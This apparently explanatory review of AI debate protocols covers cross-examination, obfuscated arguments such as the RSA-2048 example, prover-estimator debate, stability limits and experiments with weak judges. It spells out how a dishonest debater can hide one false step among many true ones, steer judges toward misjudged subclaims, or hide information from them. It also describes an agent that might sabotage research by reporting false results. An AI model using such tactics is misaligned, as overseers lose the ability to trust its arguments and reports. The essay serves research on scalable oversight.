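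In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. A short transcript can't fully describe something much longer, so a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and change the details as needed. Cross-examining isolated copies of the debater commits it to those details without writing them all down. Like the PSPACE result, this assumes unlimited computation.

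Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice", which is encouraging but is not a measured success rate. They were then mostly testing the rules on themselves, and because people can't be copied, they had to approximate cross-examination. In one version, the debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which works only if both act in good faith. In another, which they had not yet tested, a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate also answers the question.

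With AI models, the rule might make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies all give the same answer but the opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict it. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates have no secret way to coordinate, and they lose if their moves differ. Barnes and colleagues suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They also worried that cross-examination could give dishonest debaters new ways to cause confusion and force a draw.

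### Who chooses the next topic

If the judge chose which disputed claim the debate pursues, they would only be guessing, but the debaters may know where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues at first let the dishonest debater choose, so that any success would hold in the worst case. If the choice is random, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a point the judge understands.

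Barnes and Christiano's solution was to let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. After each round, both say whether they will do this. If only one will, that debater chooses. If both will, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither will, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times, expose the flaw and win back more than they lost. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep giving up points but will never find a flaw.

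The penalty for each choice has to be small compared with the reward for winning. If each choice deducts one point and a win earns ten, pursuing a flaw twelve rounds down loses points overall.

The scoring also needs to change for claims that debaters are unsure of. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Under one such rule, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, of which 98 are true, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

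### Arguments that depend on too many steps

All these rules work best when the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano came to believe that dishonest debaters can often make arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Li and colleagues propose a rule for such cases that limits how much an argument may depend on any one step.

In their example, one debater claims that most of the published papers in a field support some assumption, and lists which ones do. Suppose the debater lists 66 of 99 papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. The opponent doesn't need to know which ones, because a listed paper chosen at random has about a one-in-four chance of being a false entry. The debate then moves on to that paper. But if the debater lists only 50 papers, a single false entry could overturn the majority,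 and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, the opponent can instead win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

As in the earlier schemes, the debate continues until the judge can rule on a single small claim. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. The previous protocol of this kind offered a weaker guarantee, because the best reply to a dishonest debater could depend in complicated ways on that debater's strategy.

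The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. If the chance at each of five levels is one in four, about one debate in 1,000 exposes the lie, and it would take around 3,000 debates to be 95% sure of exposing it. Checking everything, by comparison, could mean examining 99⁵ small claims, or about 9.5 billion.

Debaters also can't use any argument that depends on every one of its steps, even if all of them are correct. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable where each step rests on fallible human judgement, since one mistaken judgement would overturn the conclusion. But long mathematical proofs normally have this form. To defend the result of such a proof under the new rule, an honest debater would need to find a different argument that could survive a few errors, and there may not be one.

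## The objection that debate meets the same difficulty

In the debates that worked, the honest side knew which part of the argument to attack. The critic of the long proof knew that page 12 settled the matter, and the ideal debater in the dispute over primes below 2³⁰⁰ knew which half of the range contained the lie. A debater who knows only that the conclusion is false gains much less from extra rounds, because they have to guess where to attack in each one.

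Debate has the same weakness as single critiques when the critic can detect a flaw but can't put it into words. The critic can object that something is wrong, then say the same about smaller and smaller claims, and the judge may never get anything to check.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, after changing the rules of debate to deal with evasion and ambiguity, and they had no fix for it. They call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can find the few wrong steps among the many right ones.

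### No factor below X, no factor above X

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, but no publicly known method could find them in a practical amount of time. As of December 1, 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed the number as unbroken. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes rumours, backed by little evidence, of a much faster method. Such a method would invalidate this example, but the objection requires only some problem in which errors are hard to find.

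Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater answers that it does, based on a primality test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims separately that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X.

As stated, both claims would be false if X fell between the two primes. A careful liar would consider only the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, which include exactly one of the primes, and split that range at X. One claim is then true and the other false. If the honest debater always knew which to attack, they could find the prime by halving the range about a thousand times, and so factor RSA-2048. If they guess instead, their chance of being right in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million.

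Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The judge could learn that experts can find mistakes in a proof about a primality test but can't find the factors of huge numbers, and could then distrust any argument that depends on finding such factors. They were more worried about arguments with no such warning sign.

### A recipe for arguments nobody can fault

The dishonest debater can start from any answer. They choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must support the answer if the judge accepts it, and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or are allowed to assume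 many false claims, which makes a false answer easy to defend.

The dishonest debater's strategy can be stated exactly in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater asserts A and also asserts that if A is true, so is F. If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, but the honest debater can identify it only by knowing whether A is true.

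The dishonest debater then supports the first assertion with another even-odds claim, B, and the second with C. This gives four assertions, and again exactly one is false.

| The facts | The only false assertion |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | If B, then A |
| A false, B false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A true, C true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A true, C false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

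Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 assertions, of which 1,023 are true.

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Nothing near the top of these arguments indicated which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it short of checking every statement. This is suggestive evidence from a small group working on one kind of question. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically".

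### Why the judge can't tell the difference

If a judge refused to accept any long argument that the opponent insists contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could use that rule to block honest arguments, which can also be long. In the RSA debate, the honest debater says one of the two claims about X must be wrong, without identifying which. The dishonest debater can reply that some step in the proof of the primality test must be wrong, also without identifying it.

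Suppose the judge has to decide whether a 1,024-step argument is sound or contains a single false step, and checks 100 steps at random. All 100 will pass if the argument is sound, but they will also pass about 90% of the time if it contains a false step. If they do all pass, a judge who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should put the chance that the argument is sound at about 53%.

The honest debater might persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. But the honest debater may not know whether that is true, or may know it only from experience they can't explain, such as a feel for which approaches to a physics problem tend to go wrong. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of each argument expanded, there were already around 30 statements. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence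 in a single statement to side with the honest debater.

So the judge is in much the same position as with a single critique. If they accept arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if they reject arguments because of a vague doubt, a dishonest critic can defeat a true argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if the honest debater has limited computation, we can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater could verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the power of debate from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast randomized procedure can check. This limit excludes much of what experts know. For example, a physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence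 to someone who knows no physics.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to require the whole argument at the start instead of narrowing the dispute. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), and in the later *Debate is efficient with your time*, the proposer writes out every step and the judge checks only the step that the critic disputes.

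The honest side then needs only limited computation, even against an opponent with no limit. An honest proposer follows the procedure correctly, so even an unlimited critic has no mistake to find. An honest critic follows the same procedure and looks for a line that differs from the proposer's. Either job takes little longer than doing the task once, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

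The procedure can include steps that depend on human opinion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest statistically. The proposer predicts what an expert would say about each study. The critic can dispute one prediction, and a person then settles the dispute. Where human judgements vary, the proposer predicts how often the answer would be yes, and the judge collects several answers to test the prediction.

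The liar in the RSA debate can't win under these rules. Showing that no number in the range divides RSA-2048 would take a line for each candidate, and there are far too many to list. The honest debater can write out the primality test in full.

But the protocol works only if the proposer can write an argument whose every step people could judge, and that argument may be impossibly long. A model trained on a vast body of data may have learned shortcuts that no person would accept without a full explanation. If its reasoning takes a million steps, and each expands into a million that a person could judge, the full argument has a trillion steps. Expanding only the step that the critic disputes would reduce this to about two million, but the critic would again have to know which step to dispute, and the proposer could again hide one false step among the rest.

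*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a possible test for bluffing. In the RSA case, the critic multiplies two primes that it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the product. If the copy claims that a range contains no factor when the critic knows it does, the critic has shown that the copy is bluffing. This requires test questions with known answers that the copy can't distinguish from real ones, and for some problems even one such question is hard to make. A reader also objected that the copy could say it doesn't know. The reply was that this answer would count against the proposer only if the test and the original question were similarly difficult, but the respondents didn't know a useful way to formalise that assumption.

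### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) go back to narrowing the dispute but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The proposer becomes a prover, who breaks a claim into subclaims, and the critic becomes an estimator, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.

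For a small invented example, suppose a prover claims that a drug works, and everyone agrees that this is so if at least two of three trials are sound. In fact, all three are. The debate goes as follows:

1. The estimator gives the main claim a probability, say 30%, and the prover says this is too low.
2. The prover lists three subclaims, one for the soundness of each trial.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of sound and unsound trials. Together these imply a new probability for the main claim.
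4. If the new probability is above 30%, as the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it is below 30%, the prover loses in the same way.
5. The prover picks the trial with the least accurate estimate and says that this estimate is too low. In a longer debate, that trial would become the claim for another round. Here the judge rules on it directly, and the prover gains the difference between the ruling and the estimate.

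The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and it can't defend a false estimate of 30% for long. If it admits that the trials are probably sound, it contradicts that estimate. To stay consistent, it has to give at least one trial a probability of about 53% or lower of being sound, and the judge will find that trial sound.

The stakes rise at each stage by a factor of ρ (rho), so that exposing a lie late in the debate outweighs the earlier gain from it. For three sound trials, ρ can be 1.5, which makes the stakes about 0.44, 0.67 and 1. The prover also receives an initial payment, which on average equals the first stake times the probability that the estimator initially gave to the prover's answer.

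| What the estimator does | Initial payment | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Says 30%, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Says 30%, then 53% for each trial | 0.13 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

These are averages, because a random draw from the estimator's probabilities decides each score. Lying costs the estimator 0.16 either way.

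The same rules defeat the liar in the RSA debate. The estimator knows from the primality test that the claim of no factors is false, so it gives that claim a probability of 0%. It gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor, and specifies that exactly one half contains one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. The prover then has to say whether 50% is too high or too low for one of the halves, but it doesn't know which half contains the factor either. Its guesses gain nothing on average, so it loses even though the estimator never locates the flaw.

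### What the stability condition excludes

An honest prover can fail under these rules if its argument is too delicate. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of them correct and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. By that estimate, each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. The prover knows that the true figure is 100%, but correcting the estimate for one step earns only a thousandth of the final stake.

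Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, which means that small errors about its parts can't cause a large error about the whole. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims and M the agreed rule for combining them. Let z′ be a set of answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero, whenever each answer in z′ has at most an ε chance of differing from the true one,

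Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ·ε.

With three sound trials, the conclusion can be wrong at most 1.5 times as often as the most doubtful subclaim. With 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, because an error of 0.001 on each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong. The prover needs only one stable argument, even if there are also unstable arguments for the same conclusion.

The original paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the project later, found and corrected the error. The condition above comes from the July 2026 revision.

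In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if it can answer every subclaim correctly, however much computation the estimator has. In the drug example, d is 1 and the guaranteed payoff is 0.44.

The estimator's guarantee doesn't require stability. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

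(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. A prover that lies on a fifth of questions therefore gives up about a fifth of the payoff it could have guaranteed itself by being honest.

This second guarantee would be hard to apply in practice. The estimator's extra computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator by a method that requires the true answers, so nobody could use that method on a question people can't already settle. Training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way.

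The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post explaining the result, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes similar models, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim. This condition suits medicine or history better than mathematics. Even in medicine or history, someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and three studies that agree may all rely on the same faulty data.

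### A limit on protocols of this kind

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a rule that lets a critic reject an argument for being too sensitive. The rule covers the same stable arguments and gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, which limits a liar's average reward over many questions and so may fail on some of them. Under the newer rule, a false answer to any individual question has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing each time the debate is run.

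They also prove that this is close to the best possible result for each question, which is why they call the protocol instance-optimal. Suppose even the best argument for an answer has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, and the critic and judge can learn about the smallest claims only by checking them one at a time. To be wrong with probability at most e, whether the answer is true or false, they need at least

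(1 − 2e)·ρ^d

checks. With ρ = 4, five levels and a 10% chance of error, that is about 820. If each claim instead depends on all of its 99 subclaims, ρ is 99 and the minimum is about 7.6 billion.

This result makes part of the objection precise. If its assumptions hold, no new rule about who speaks next or who chooses the topic will make debate work for long chains of necessary steps. The assumption most open to challenge is that the critic learns about the smallest claims only by checking them. A critic that understands the subject may be able to guess where a mistake is, and Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use this ability.

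*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover that must convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this method works if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements were wrong, or if those judgements have a special algebraic structure. The first condition is closely related to stability, so it also excludes long chains of necessary steps. It is hard to imagine human opinions meeting the second.

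### How far the 2025 result should change minds

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why not. Many people who knew about the problem had presumably thought it let liars win, and the new protocol prevents that.

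Barnes answered that the problem had always been to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many true ones too. Barnes added that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

Barnes seems to be right on that narrower question. An honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of necessary steps still loses. But the protocol accepts long arguments that are stable, even when some of their steps are doubtful, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. Obfuscation therefore does not defeat every debate of this kind between models with limited computation, though we learn little from this about how many important questions have stable arguments.

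The first of two remaining hopes Barnes described is that obfuscated arguments will rarely matter in practice. Barnes now thinks it plausible that the 2020 recipe fails for many claims, and that the honest debaters in those experiments could have made more use of independent evidence. There do seem to be exceptions, such as a model that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without ever seeing a translation. It could be right about what a sentence means but have no compact argument to offer a judge who reads only one of the languages.

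The other hope is a protocol that detects whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. In the RSA debate, their knowledge of mathematics lets them quickly recognise a false lemma in the proof of the primality test, but doesn't help them find a factor. A judge who could reliably tell these situations apart could trust the proof despite its many necessary steps, but none of these protocols can tell them apart yet.

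Experiments could show how common the problem is, but Irving thinks those run since 2020 have been too weak to detect it. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained judges who engage closely with each debate, and to return to the high accuracy targets of the early experiments.

### What must hold outside the theorems

The UK AI Security Institute's paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need, besides a good protocol, to argue that an AI agent trained through debate is safe to use. The agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

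That argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest once it is in use, and the company is using it in a way that can tolerate some errors.

The theorems address only the claim that success in debate means honesty. They don't prove that training will find the winning strategies, and it might not if the model never tries them. The sketch relies on further training during deployment to keep the agent honest. A model that is honest on average can still lie occasionally, which may be acceptable if the company repeats important experiments but not if one false result could cause a disaster.

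Stable arguments alone do not guarantee that winning requires honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they write, and that people might make systematic errors. The second problem is basic because the theorems treat people's judgments of the smallest claims as true. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if judges always found claims with a negative tone improbable. Since the prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, it could steer the debate toward those that people misjudge. Irving replied that such a bias can make the result unsafe even if people check every branch of the argument, although some protocols may resist some kinds of error. Irving was particularly concerned about using these methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

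## Whether judges weigh critiques well, and whether later rounds change their verdicts

Theorems about debate assume that judges are reliable, and experiments can test how far this holds for real judges. The simplest experiments use people or existing language models as judges, with debaters that haven't been trained to win. They can measure how a judge evaluates a critique and whether a reply changes the verdict, but not what happens once critics learn to exploit the judge.

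### Judges who lack the text and judges who lack the skill

Researchers can imitate a debater who knows more than the judge by hiding information from the judge. Several teams did this with questions about long passages that the debaters could read and quote but the judge could not see.

As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on such questions. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive.

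Judges in these experiments lack the text, but debaters can quote it to them. The quotation supplies missing evidence, as the death registry did in the trial with missing patients. A judge who lacks the skill to check an argument is worse off, because they may have all the evidence and still not know who is right. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges of this kind on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

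Part of debate's advantage over consultancy also came from how the researchers set up the comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant in these experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time, however much the consultant knew. In practice, a model would normally defend its own answer, and a strong model's answer is right more than half the time.

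### Five strong models and their weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested judges who could see everything but were less skilled than the debaters. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program could mark every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were correct.

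In the debates, a strong model answered a question as proposer. Another copy, as critic, decided whether the answer was right and argued for that opinion. In each of two further rounds, both wrote speeches at the same time, and a weaker model then ruled on the answer. In the consultancies, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers also ran short versions, in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening message in a debate, or only the answer in a consultancy.

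Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For right answers, let H be the number the judge accepts, M the number the judge rejects by mistake, and A the number of wrong answers the judge accepts. Then

F1 = 2H / (2H + A + M).

A second F1, calculated the same way, measures how well the judge picks out wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is 70% accurate but has an F1 of 0.82 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

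The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone, and the difference in macro-F1 between full debate and consultancy, in hundredths.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
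| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped on the first three pairings. On the other two, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a benefit of three to five points.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pairing, accepted wrong answers fell from 16.0% of all answers under consultancy to 8.7% under debate. They fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Judges mistakenly rejected right answers almost as often under both, so the critics were not winning by making judges suspicious of every answer, as the persuasive critic in the earlier arithmetic could.

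Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding a second consultant with its own answer did not measurably improve the larger Qwen judge and made the smallest judge worse.

Debate's gain over consultancy on the first pairing depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. A simpler prompt raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancies, the comparison condition, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debates, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. In one debate under the original prompt, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that the previous line of code ruled out.

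Sceptical instructions don't always backfire. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, although the effect differed between models. When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical instructions, gpt-oss-20B did worse, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. Developers probably have to test these instructions on each judge.

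### A critic worth hearing and a judge who checks

Every debater in the experiment was better at grading answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of problems but grading 76% to 91% of answers correctly. People usually expect critics to help because of this gap, but it appeared in all five pairings, so it can't explain why two judges gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The larger Qwen critic had a macro-F1 of about 0.86 on this task, while its judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer. After reading the critic's opening message, the judge scored 0.85, which closed nearly all of the gap. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was either no better than the judge or better by less than a point.

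The second condition is that the judge must check the critique's claims, rather than just summarise what each side said and decide whom to believe. Another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done some checking of its own. Each range below covers the full and short versions.

| Debaters and judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
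|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two judges checked less when they had a critic, with rates falling from 67–82% to 16–31%. Nobody has compared the labels behind these rates with human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is too large to be labelling noise. A critic is supposed to help the judge decide where to check, but these judges seem to have treated having one as a reason not to check.

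In one programming problem, a critique worked as intended. The task was to arrange n points in a branching tree so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a total s, where a point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for example, the top point's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size at least 1, so no tree has a total below 5. A judge without a critic worked through the problem's sample cases, found that the program passed them, and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the program would attempt an impossible tree, and rejected it.

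In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero, though it got the program's output wrong. Theright output was 1, the program printed 4, and the critic said it printed 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and dismissed the critique with 99% confidence, although it could have worked out the real output in a few lines of arithmetic.

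A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when given a true, relevant and sufficient critique that is easy to check. This matters because the single-critique case assumes that a judge who can confirm a flaw will do so.

The evidence for the two conditions is weaker than it appears from the cases. Both held on three pairings and both failed on the other two, so the experiment can't separate them. Even a diligent gpt-oss judge would have gained little from a critic that was no better at marking than the judge. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that both conditions may partly reflect general ability, and that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

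Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal left out mathematics problems with a single final answer because, in trial debates, models often reached the right number through reasoning that made no sense. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their own summary of the work, reports that the same thing happened on olympiad problems from the past few months, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation. This problem bears on all debate experiments of this kind, because a critic can correctly expose a bad step and so lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

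### What the replies changed

On the three pairings where debate helped, judges did about as well after the critic's opening message as after the full debate, which cost two to four times as much to run. The table compares each judge's verdicts in the short and full debates on the same answers. It also gives the number of debates in which the critic disagreed with the proposer, calculated from the reported percentages.

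| Debaters and judge | Debates | Verdicts changed | Critic disagreed | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 36 | −0.8 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 25 | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 221 | +0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 178 | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 322 | −0.2 points |

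On the pairings where debate worked, the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. These figures may understate the speeches' effect, because in at least two thirds of the debates on every pairing, the critic agreed with the proposer and there was no critique to answer. If all the changes happened in the remaining debates, the later speeches changed 16% of the disputed verdicts with the larger Qwen judge and 41% with the smallest judge. These are upper limits, since a few judges also changed their verdicts when both sides agreed.

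Even where many verdicts changed, the judges hardly became more accurate. With the smallest judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. The reported error rates imply a net increase of about 39 right answers accepted and 37 wrong ones. After the opening message alone, the judge had rejected about 113 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so its accuracy could improve only if the later speeches restored right answers at a little over twice the rate of wrong ones. They did so by a small margin, and the judge made two fewer mistakes in 988 verdicts.

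The judge couldn't weigh the counter-critiques well. The proposer's replies mainly made the judge more likely to accept answers, good or bad.

Critics could also repeat a mistake after it was corrected. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program but forgot a step that lowers a counter, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same faulty working. On code, between 3.0% and 10.7% of all debates had a critic who objected to a right answer. More rounds would help here only if the judge could see that the proposer's correction was right, and then one reply should be enough.

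### How much this counts against more rounds

The argument for longer debates relied on cases like the proof about finite sets, where the critic needed another turn to quote page 12. But a critic of a program can start with an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that input by hand. The dispute then starts with the kind of small, checkable claim that a debate is supposed to reach after several rounds. For work like this, the experiment is good evidence that developers can stop at one critique and save the cost of more rounds.

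This result is much weaker evidence about work in which the first critique can't be checked. Elasky and colleagues tested verdicts on existing models' answers and leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters, and found that an extra reply helped a judge they had deliberately weakened but not their standard judge.

The experiment is also a weak test of hostile counter-critiques. The instructions described a collaborative review in which both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed, so the critic had no reason to object to a good answer. More importantly, nothing had taught the proposer to defend a bad answer persuasively. When it defended a wrong answer, it had usually made an honest mistake and was probably repeating the reasoning behind it. The original prompt had also warned the judge not to trust that defence.

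A hostile proposer would look for the reply most likely to fool its particular judge. Almost any reply seems to have been fairly effective against the smallest judge. The three better judges resisted sincere replies, which is encouraging, but a proposer that had practised against them might find replies that work.

Another drawback of allowing the critic to agree is that critics endorsed wrong answers in 7% to 20% of debates, so those answers went undisputed. A critic who had to argue against every answer might have found some of those flaws, but would also have had to invent objections to all the right answers. Testing how judges handle invented objections requires debaters with assigned sides.

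### People who corrected themselves

In their October 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The statements in one pair differed on whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. The researchers assigned each statement to a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, and the two copies debated for three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. People chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers balanced each group between people who began with a true belief about the general topic and people who began with a false one.

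Among 92 people who each judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final scores are only about nine points apart, which could be chance with groups this small, and the debate group had more room to improve. The individual changes of verdict are more convincing evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. Consultants changed more minds, but about equally in both directions, with 16 people switching to the true statement and 18 to the false one.

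People's average confidence also rose, from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. This was the older, harsher form of the comparison, in which the consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. A consultant who could choose its side would presumably have done better.

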